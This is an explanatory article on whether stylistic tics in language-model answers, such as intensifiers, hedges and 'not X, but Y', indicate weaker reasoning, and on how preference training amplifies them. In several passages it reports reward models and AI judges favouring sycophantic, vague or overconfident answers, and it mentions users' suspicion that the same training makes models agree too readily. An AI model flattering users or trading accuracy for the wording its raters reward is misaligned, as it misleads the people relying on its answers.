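# Do Stylistic Tics in AI Model Outputs Signal Weaker Reasoning?

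## What would it mean for a verbal tic to signal weak reasoning?

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the same openings, emphatic words and contrasts in answers on unrelated subjects, often enough for readers to recognise them. Many readers find these phrases tiresome, and some treat them as evidence that the content is poor. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers of papers on natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) objected to the constant use of "rather than" and took it as a sign of declining quality. A repeated phrase could be a sign of a bad answer, a weak model, or a flaw in how a company trained the model. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be true without the others.

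Consider three invented answers to the question why bread dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen:

- "Yeast makes gas more slowly in the cold, so the dough takes longer to rise."
- "Here's why this happens: yeast clearly makes gas more slowly in the cold, so the dough takes genuinely longer to rise."
- "I think yeast makes gas more slowly in the cold, so the dough probably takes longer to rise."

All three give the same cause and effect, so if the explanation were false, it would be false in all three. The differences in wording have names. An *intensifier*, such as "genuinely" here or "truly" and "very" elsewhere, adds emphasis without adding a fact. A *certainty phrase*, such as "clearly" or "I'm certain", presents a claim as sure; researchers also call it a booster or strengthener. A *hedge*, such as "I think" or "probably", presents a claim as unsure. A *stock frame* is a ready-made opening,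 transition or contrast, such as "here's why this happens" or "it's not X, it's Y".

Certainty phrases and hedges convey something about how likely a statement is to be true. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) gives the example "You misunderstood this paragraph", which a speaker can strengthen with "I am sure that" or weaken with "might have". One can check such wording by measuring how often the statements expressed with certainty turn out to be right. Intensifiers and stock frames cannot be checked this way. "Genuinely longer", for example, does not express a particular probability, so any link between "genuinely" and accuracy would have to be indirect.

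Researchers usually find these words with lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "might", "perhaps" and "probably" as hedges and "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely" as boosters. It ignores a match if a negation appears in the three preceding words, since "not clearly" expresses doubt. Such a list cannot determine whether the passage needed the word, so it cannot distinguish a tic from a justified hedge or booster.

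*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and users' complaints, defines a *verbal tic* as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Because a tic is recurrent, nobody can identify one from a single answer. "Here's why this happens" is a tic only if the model also opens answers about tax law or knitting with it, or keeps repeating it in one long conversation. Frequency alone doesn't make an expression a tic, because repetition can serve a communicative need. Technical writing has to repeat its terms, and an explicit transition can help a reader follow an argument.

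Wu and colleagues accordingly propose two measures, each for one model, one language and one subject area at a time:

- Response incidence = answers that contain the phrase ÷ all answers.
- Contextually unwarranted incidence = answers with at least one unnecessary or inappropriate use ÷ all answers.

Suppose that 300 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a phrase, and an annotator finds a needless use in 120 of them. The incidence is 30% and the unwarranted incidence is 12%. A program can compute the incidence, but the unwarranted incidence depends on judgement. Because judgements differ, Wu and colleagues want studies to publish how far their annotators agree. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that two experienced researchers seldom picked the same uses of "rather than" when marking the ones that annoyed them.

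A model can use a phrase often but rarely use it wrongly. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y" in answers from five commercial models. In their English example, a reply says that the bottleneck in a computer "is not the CPU, but disk I/O". The contrast is useful if the user has just upgraded the processor without success. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the contrast is correct but unneeded. If the reply has already ruled the processor out, the contrast is redundant. The five models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts did. The researchers classified 307 of the models' uses, with a language model proposing labels that were then audited, and found that 52.8% were correct but unneeded. Only four, or 1.30%, were defective, a category that covers false or contradictory contrasts, views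 attributed to people who do not hold them, and wording that disrupts the reading. In the human texts, 33.3% of uses were also unneeded, though that sample had just 33 cases.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, that a sentence containing the tic is usually wrong. Peng and colleagues did not test whether answers full of needless contrasts contain more errors elsewhere.

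### Training and confidence

A *base model* learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then use *preference training*, which rewards the answers that raters prefer. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer can train the assistant directly on these comparisons, or first train a *reward model* to predict the raters' choices and then use its scores to train the assistant. The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In every version, the rater judges the wording and substance of an answer together.

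Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, text produced while working towards the final answer. Users often see only part of this trace, or none of it. Wu and colleagues want researchers to annotate traces and answers separately, because a habitual opening inside a trace is poor evidence about the answer that follows.

Research on confidence often uses two measures. *Calibration* is how closely expressed confidence matches the share of answers that are right. As Ulmer and colleagues put it, predictions with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45 times out of 100. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

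A model can do perfectly on either calibration or AUROC and badly on the other. If a model is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to everything it writes, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same label. If a model attaches "99% sure" to every right answer and "98% sure" to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but anyone who took the 98% at face value would be badly misled.

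Training can make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones while making it worse calibrated. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. Tuning generally had this effect when they measured confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, or from how often repeated attempts agree. Confidence that the models put into words became better calibrated. An intensifier such as "genuinely" or a stock frame carries no probability that could be too high or too low, so we can only ask whether it separates right answers from wrong ones.

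### Weaker than what?

The claim that a phrase signals weaker reasoning omits what the reasoning is weaker than. At least four comparisons are possible.

An editor going through a draft compares *sentences within one answer* to see whether those with "clearly" contain the mistake more often than their neighbours do. Testing this requires someone to judge each sentence separately, which is slow. Peng and colleagues came close to this by labelling individual contrasts.

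Most studies of confidence compare different answers from the same model. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines a marker's confidence as the share of correct answers among those in which a given model uses that marker on a given set of questions. If, in an invented case, a model writes "I'm fairly sure" in 50 answers and 40 of them are correct, the marker's confidence is 80% for that model on those questions, whatever the words mean in ordinary English. It might be 60% for another model.

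For someone choosing between different models, a count of tics may do little more than identify the manufacturer. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), an analysis for the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 written by nine models on the same topics. Of the patterns the models overused, 65% belonged to a single model family. Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often as the human writers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. The ranking of these models could therefore depend on whether one counts intensifiers or corrective phrases. Tics also change over time. Eleven well-known tells have weakened by 21% to 50% on average across the families, while new ones have appeared. Anyone who counts the well-known tells will therefore tend to find more of them in older, less capable models, even if tics are unrelated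 to reasoning.

Researchers can also compare *one model before and after training*. In all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues examined, "not X, but Y" was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. It was more frequent still in the two families with a later checkpoint from preference training. Fine-tuning also makes a model useful for answering questions, so a model can easily gain a tic and real competence at the same time.

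A result from one of these comparisons is a poor guide to another. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a study of redundancy in reasoning traces, gives an example involving trace length rather than phrasing. On a set of mathematics problems, it found that an unusually long trace was a sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1 and in models that learned from its outputs. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right among its longest tenth of traces, only a few points below its best. A user who had learned from using DeepSeek-R1 to distrust long traces would discard mostly correct answers from Qwen3.

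### Four explanations

Whether a phrase tends to appear alongside errors or is simply common everywhere, several explanations could fit the pattern, and they have different implications for what a reader should do.

A verbal tic may cover a gap in the argument. For example, a model might write "clearly, the series converges" at the hardest step of a proof without giving a reason. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. People sometimes write "clearly" when they skip a step, and a model trained on their text could learn to do the same. If this account is right, unsupported sentences should contain more of these phrases than sound sentences in the same answer.

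Or the phrase may be a habit that makes the prose worse without affecting the reasoning. The model then uses it about as often in good answers as in bad ones, and a reader who trusts an answer less because of it is reacting to noise.

Verbal tics and errors may also share a cause. Hard questions lead to more errors, and they may also lead to longer answers with more emphasis, hedging and signposting. If so, tics and errors will be correlated across questions of mixed difficulty, and the correlation will disappear when we compare questions of equal difficulty. Length alone can produce a similar correlation, since a longer answer has more room for both tics and mistakes.

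Finally, the phrase may be evidence of a fault in training but little evidence about the answer itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Engineers traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. That reward tended to give higher scores to outputs with creature words, and the habit then spread to conversations where the personality was switched off. A user who saw a goblin in an explanation of sorting algorithms had no reason to doubt the algorithm, though OpenAI had reason to examine its rewards. Some users suspect that the "genuinely" in the answers of Anthropic's Claude models has a similar history.

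The training account and the habit account can both be true. A word can be useless as a warning about any single answer and still be good evidence that a reward reinforced something its designers didn't intend. The word alone is not enough to establish whether the same reward also taught the model to reason badly.

### How far a phrase can shift the odds

A phrase may be more common in wrong answers than in right ones and still be of little use to a reader trying to spot errors. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, so a reader should put the chance of error at 20% before looking at the wording. A certain phrase appears in 60% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, or 120 wrong answers and 400 right ones. Seeing the phrase therefore raises the estimated chance of error to 120 out of 520, or 23%, an increase of three percentage points.

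Now take a rarer phrase, found in 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. It appears in 20 wrong answers and 16 right ones, and 20 out of 36 is 56%. A reader who meets this phrase has good reason to check. What matters is the ratio between the two rates, and Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of error after seeing the phrase = odds of error before × (rate in wrong answers ÷ rate in right answers)

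Before we see either phrase, the odds that an answer is wrong are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The common phrase multiplies those odds by 1.2 and the rare one by 5. A phrase found in every answer multiplies them by 1, so the chance of error stays at 20%. This counts against the popular suspicion that tics signal weak reasoning, because the phrases readers notice most appear in nearly every answer, so they help least in telling wrong answers from right ones.

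The rare phrase can be a useful warning when it appears, but it is missing from 180 of the 200 wrong answers. Its absence is little reassurance, since 19% of the 964 answers without it are wrong. Used alone to rank all the answers, with ties counted as half, it has an AUROC of 0.54, slightly below the common phrase's 0.55.

The model's overall error rate matters as well. If the model improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, and the rare phrase still appears in 10% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, then an answer containing the phrase has only a 9% chance of being wrong. Readers who learned to distrust the phrase on a weaker model would mostly be doubting correct answers.

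### Difficulty as a hidden cause

A phrase can also seem to signal error across a mix of easy and hard questions even when it has no link to error among questions of the same difficulty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. It gets 5% of the easy questions wrong and uses the phrase in 20% of those answers. It gets 40% of the hard questions wrong and uses the phrase in 60% of those answers. Within each group, the phrase appears at the same rate in right and wrong answers.

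| Answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with the phrase | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Easy, without it | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Hard, with the phrase | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Hard, without it | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All, with the phrase | 800 | 250 | 31% |
| All, without it | 1,200 | 200 | 17% |

The phrase appears more often on hard questions, where errors are also more common. Its AUROC for predicting errors is 0.60 across all the questions, but 0.50, no better than chance, within both the easy and the hard groups. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the phrase nearly doubles the risk of error.

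A reader who doesn't know how hard a question is could still sensibly take the phrase as a hint that it is hard, but the phrase wouldn't help them choose between two answers to the same question. Training the model to drop the phrase, and changing nothing else, would leave all 450 errors in place.

Pooling data can hide a link between a stylistic cue and accuracy, or create one. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measured how features of reasoning traces, including length, correlated with accuracy, separately for each model and difficulty level. For Claude 3.7, it found no significant correlation across all of GPQA, a set of science questions, but did find one within the hard graduate-level questions. An overall result therefore doesn't prove whether a cue is informative.

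A fair test compares right and wrong answers from the same model to the same question and adjusts for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) does this for hedges in reasoning traces. In one of its tasks, H-ARC, wrong attempts contained about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones after these adjustments, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. In another task, Cortes, the estimated difference was also positive, but its margin of error included zero.

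## Why do trained models repeat the same phrases?

Language models pick up many of their verbal tics in post-training, most likely because the people and programs rating their answers slightly favour certain wording and training exaggerates that preference. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation on open models, but only the developers of commercial models can fully check it for those models.

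### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training starts with raters choosing between pairs of answers. Suppose two answers to a medical question are equally accurate, but only one contains the words "crucial" and "underscores". A hurried rater may find that answer more professional. If raters chose such answers 52 times out of 100, nobody would notice the bias by looking at individual choices.

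A reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 52.5%. The comparisons used to train the model record which answer won but not why, so if a word appears slightly more often in the winners, the model can learn to score answers higher for using that word.

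The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. In the standard mathematical treatment of RLHF, the best trade-off between the two has a simple form:

odds of using a phrase after training = odds before × e^(score gap ÷ β)

Here the score gap is what the phrase adds to an answer's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model uses a phrase in 1% of its answers before training, and the phrase adds 0.1 to the score. If β is 0.1, the share rises to 2.7%. If β is 0.02, it rises to 60%, even though raters prefer the answer with the phrase only 52.5% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and a phrase won't add the same amount to every answer. But the calculation shows how a slight preference can produce a strong habit, because training optimises for high scores rather than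 for matching the raters' proportions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum and can exaggerate preferences in the same way.

The phrase can then spread to other models, because developers often use one model's answers as examples for the supervised fine-tuning of the next. The new model learns to imitate the phrase along with everything else in those answers.

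### Where "delve" came from

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for the origin of the best-known tic of the early chatbots. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in the biomedical database PubMed for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason such as a new disease, and stopped at 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had. These "focal words" include "delve", "intricate" and "underscores". In PubMed, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

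The focal words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so training data seemed an unlikely source. A collection of regional varieties of English did not support the theory that ChatGPT picked up "delve" from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. However, the collection has only about a million words for most varieties.

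To test whether architecture or algorithms explain the repetition, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that largely share both, the base model and one that had been through fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured per-word entropy, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable for the base model (1.616 and 1.633), but ChatGPT's were easier to predict than human ones for the trained version (0.886 against 1.051). This points towards the later training as a source of the repetition.

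Juzek and Ward had no access to ChatGPT's training data, and their entropy test covers whole abstracts, so the difference might not come from the focal words. They still suspect that data and architecture have some influence. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without focal words, and found no significant preference overall. But participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

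In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same two researchers gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct, its post-trained version, and had each write a continuation. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

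The researchers then tested whether raters like these words. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, discarded versions containing notorious words such as "delve", and scored the rest by how many Instruct-favoured words they contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. For 30 abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of similar length. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose the higher-scoring version in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after the researchers excluded inattentive participants.

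The account depends on a slight preference like this one, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. A chi-squared test gives p < 0.01, but it assumes that all the ratings are independent, and each participant could give 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2, but that score compares the estimate with zero. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, a difference that chance could explain.

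Participants chose the high-scoring version 54.5% of the time when it lacked the word "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it contained it. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out as "delve" did. If so, a word can lose its advantage with raters once they recognise it, which would help explain why well-known signs of AI writing fade and new ones replace them.

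Post-training isn't responsible for every overused word. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) compares human, base and post-trained text in six families of open models, using 42,000 abstracts. It estimates how much of each word's overuse appears only after the base stage. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the post-trained model's. The post-trained rate is 10 points above the human rate and 8 points above the base rate. The estimate is the smaller gap, 8, minus the 2 points by which the base rate already exceeds the human rate, which leaves 6.

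On this measure, "furthermore" rose 7.5 points after the base stage and "crucial" rose 5.2. But "suggest" was already 9.6 points above the human rate in the base models and was 9.3 points above it in the post-trained ones, so its overuse must come mostly from something other than post-training. The comparison also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, since both happen between the two versions.

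Hamilton and Mimno (2026) could examine the training stages separately in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* because the Allen Institute for AI has published OLMo 3's training data. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, including OLMo, using prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, and the name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

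Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, or under 4%, contained any of the 11 words, yet the pattern came to dominate the model's output. The share of stories with at least one of them was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would leave lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. They didn't test this, and because they left out the rejected answers, their figures can't show that raters preferred lighthouses. Still, the case shows that repetition isn't always a sign of error, since a story has no correct setting.

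Models from different developers also vary widely in how often they use em dashes, and Meta's Llama produces none. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that models trained on similar text would use them at similar rates if the habit came straight from that text. But developers differ in how they select data and in the default instructions they give their models, so the variation alone doesn't show that preference training is the cause.

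### What reward models and AI judges favour

A reward model may strongly favor a kind of wording that human raters only slightly prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers to the same question. They used a language model to exaggerate one feature in an answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. One sycophantic rewrite begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and later calls something "truly amazing", so it contains an intensifier as well as flattery.

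Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choice was compared with the choices of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. The commercial models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. On average, the reward models tended to give higher scores to answers with more of a feature (correlation of +0.36), while people mildly preferred answers with less of it (−0.12).

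To find out where the reward models had learned this, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from their training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had picked that answer 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary answers and so be a somewhat useful cue there, but it stops being useful when someone adds only jargon to an answer.

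The researchers partly removed the bias by retraining the reward models with extra comparisons in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. A reward model's preference for certain styles is therefore at least partly separable from its ability to recognise a good answer. Disagreement fell sharply for jargon and vagueness but rose by a few points for lists and sycophancy.

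Confident wording can sway automatic judges even when they assess whole research papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 504 papers, half accepted and half rejected by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a more confident style and a less confident one, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed both versions separately.

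All six models scored the confident version of a paper higher more often than the cautious one. The ratio of papers where the confident version scored higher to papers where the cautious version did ranged from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's scores also varied most when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. Sonnet scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%, and tied the rest. GPT-5.5 gave ties more often, on 72% of papers. Rewriting the papers to resemble native or non-native English had no significant effect on any of the six models' scores.

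Most of the effect seems to come from a penalty on hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed hedges and certainty phrases separately, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores given by all three models they tested. Removing certainty phrases significantly affected the scores given by only one. Human annotators also appear to dislike expressed uncertainty.

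The penalty may be partly fair, because a heavily hedged paper may claim less and the cautious versions scored somewhat lower on an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals (0.895, against 0.965 for the confident versions). Removing the hedges and certainty phrases before the check raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935, so the added wording explains only part of the difference.

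A judge's stylistic preferences can distort a test of whether style tracks quality. For 21.0% of the papers, Sonnet would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one, while the reverse was true for 2.8%. The acceptance rate for confident writing was therefore 18 percentage points higher, although both versions described the same research. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that confident writers do better science. Conversely, a judge that penalized "delve" could make the word look like a sign of poor work.

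Good agreement with people doesn't rule this problem out. Sonnet's scores for the original papers separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUROC of 0.71 and agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly more than those reviewers' scores agreed with one another. A sound test of verbal tics needs to check correctness in a way that doesn't depend on how the prose reads, such as comparing the answer to a math problem with a known solution or running a program's tests.

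### Tracing individual tics

OpenAI investigated its models' habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors, with access that outside researchers lack. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward behind the habit gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that engineers audited. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

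The habit continued in GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality. The model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and engineers found many mentions of them in its fine-tuning data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the engineers found the cause, so they added an instruction not to mention goblins to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

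This is strong evidence about how the tic arose, though OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the reward. It is also evidence that a tic can spread without an obvious loss of ability. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a falling test score, and it learned of the habit from user complaints and employee reports.

The cause of "not X, but Y" is less certain. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) blames promotional writing on the web and raters' liking for confident, emphatic answers, but concedes that this explanation is "inferential". It extends Juzek and Ward's findings about single words to a whole construction, and Boggia's measurements don't compare models before and after training. Peng and colleagues made that comparison, and their result supports Boggia's account of when the habit arises, but it doesn't establish that raters liked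 the construction.

Boggia compared human writing with text from three sizes of Claude. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal answers to questions, they used it less than people did, at 1.3 times compared with 8.2. Essays, journalism and encyclopedia articles showed no significant difference. The samples were small, and neither the difference in speeches nor the one in informal answers would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres. If the pattern holds up, it would suggest that models learn to use the construction in persuasive writing, which a count across all genres would miss.

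Boggia also found the habit easy to reduce. A one-line instruction cut it by 48% to 72% in Italian texts, depending on the genre. Fine-tuning an open model on plainer paraphrases lowered it from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words. The remaining text stayed coherent on informal inspection, but Boggia didn't measure whether its content had changed, so we can't be sure that the construction added nothing to the content.

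Users of Claude have proposed that its habit of writing "genuinely" comes from its constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants the model to have, which Anthropic uses in training. They counted "genuine" and "genuinely" 46 times in the published text. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. If a model scored Claude's answers against the constitution during training, it may have given higher scores to answers that used the constitution's vocabulary. That would be the same kind of accident as the goblins, but nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the rewards to check.

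Some users had noticed the habit in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026. The constitution could still have contributed, because Anthropic was using a version of it before publication. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training. It remains unclear which earlier models were trained on which version.

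Causation could also run the other way. Some readers suspect that an AI model wrote much of the constitution. If so, that model may have already overused "genuinely" and put the word there. Both could be true, since a document that picked up one model's habit could reinforce it in the next. Or the constitution may have little to do with it. Druck found that Gemini also overuses intensifiers, and Google doesn't train it on Anthropic's constitution. Another possible explanation is that raters like answers that sound sincere. Anthropic could settle much of this by training two otherwise identical models, one on the current constitution and the other on a version with the word replaced.

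Some users see "genuinely" as a warning that the same training has probably produced other habits that are harder to count than a repeated word, such as agreeing too readily or glossing over difficulties. The research on reward models gives this view some support, since the models that favoured jargon also favoured vague answers, which are less useful. The goblin investigation offers less support, because when OpenAI's engineers looked further, they found repeated mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which were no more harmful than the goblins. A tic gives a developer good reason to audit its rewards, but doesn't reliably predict what the audit will find.

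If tics are useful warnings, banning individual words is a bad response. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied repeated names such as Elara and Elias in 44,782 stories by 20 models. When they gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models repeated new names instead. The pattern of repetition was the same with and without the models' reasoning mode.

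## What do emphasis and hedging reveal about human speakers and writers?

People distrusted emphatic prose long before language models produced any. A column on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) advises lawyers to look for adverbs such as "obviously" in an opponent's brief and ask whether each one signals a weak or close argument. A style guide quoted in the University of Texas' *Intensifiers Part 1* claims that most readers who see "obviously" or "undoubtedly" at the start of a sentence reflexively think the opposite. If people emphasise their weakest claims, readers have some reason to suspect a model that writes the same way.

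### Emphasis in losing arguments

Lance Long, a law professor, and William Christensen, a statistician, tested the lawyers' version of this belief on appellate briefs, the written arguments each side submits in an appeal. Their 2008 article, *Clearly, Using Intensifiers Is Very Bad—Or Is It?*, reported that parties whose briefs used many intensifiers lost more often, particularly when they had brought the appeal. To the researchers' surprise, however, appellants who used many intensifiers won more often when the court's opinion was also full of them.

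The exception makes it hard to believe that judges simply punish the words. Long and Christensen (2013) revisit the possible explanations in a later article, *When Justices (Subconsciously) Attack*. Judges may grow sceptical of a brief that insists too much. Lawyers who overuse intensifiers may also write badly in other ways. Or lawyers who expect to lose may use emphasis to prop up a difficult argument, in which case the emphasis results from the weak case and has little to do with the defeat. Long and Christensen prefer this last explanation because judges also use more intensifiers when they write dissents, the opinions of those outvoted on a case. A dissenting judge has usually lost the vote already, so the wording is unlikely to be the reason for the loss.

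They examined this pattern by counting 12 words in 526 opinions from 266 US Supreme Court cases. Some were intensifiers in the narrow sense, such as "very" and "totally", and others were certainty phrases, such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly". Majority opinions contained 0.82 of these words per 1,000 words, and dissents contained 1.19, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.000004). All nine justices used them more often when dissenting.

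The difference is reliable, but it would not help much in judging a single sentence. One of these words picked at random from equal amounts of majority and dissenting text would come from a dissent about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the justices who used the most intensifiers wrote some opinions with none. Antonin Scalia used more of them in his majority opinions than four of his colleagues used in their dissents, so a reader comparing justices could easily mistake a Scalia majority opinion for a colleague's dissent. A reader who knew Anthony Kennedy's usual style would do better, because his rate more than doubled when he dissented.

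Long and Christensen attribute this to "argumentative threat," the idea that writers who believe they are losing become defensive, perhaps without noticing, and that their language shows it. But losing a vote doesn't make a dissenter wrong, and the dissenter may feel no doubt. Dissenters also write with more freedom. Scalia described the pleasure of writing an opinion without having to accommodate colleagues, whereas a justice writing for the majority needs others to sign the opinion. That need alone could keep "clearly" and "plainly" out of majority opinions.

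One of the 2008 results was that when a case produced a dissent, judges used more intensifiers in the majority opinion too, even though the majority had won. This suggests that intensifiers mark a contested case at least as much as they mark the weaker side of it. They may work like the phrase that is common on hard questions but no more common in wrong answers to them.

Researchers disagree on what words like "absolutely" and "clearly" express. Long and Christensen mention a study by Ryan Owens and Justin Wedeking, who treated these words as measures of a writer's confidence and concluded that all the justices write clearer dissents than majority opinions. Long and Christensen drew the opposite conclusion, that justices use the word "clearly" more often as matters become less clear.

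### Emphasis and hedging in lies

In experiments on lying, unlike in most court cases, researchers usually know which accounts are false. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) combined 44 studies in which software counted words in true and false accounts. The results are given as Hedges' g, a standardised difference calculated by dividing the gap between the two averages by the typical spread among accounts. A positive figure means that truthful people used the words more. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

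If the counts follow bell curves of equal width, each difference also implies an approximate AUROC for telling false accounts from true ones.

| Words counted | Studies | Difference (95% interval) | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty words | 18 | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.01) | 0.52 |
| Tentative words, such as "may" and "perhaps" | 19 | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.20) | 0.54 |
| Modal verbs | 25 | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) | 0.50 |

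Hauch found that liars used slightly fewer tentative words than truthful people and that their use of certainty words was not reliably different, despite having predicted that liars would sound less sure of themselves. Liars may hedge less because they think hedging will make them less believable. An earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which Hauch cites, fits this idea, since it found that liars were less likely to admit that they couldn't remember something. But it also found that liars gave listeners a stronger impression of uncertainty, which may come from their voice or manner rather than their words.

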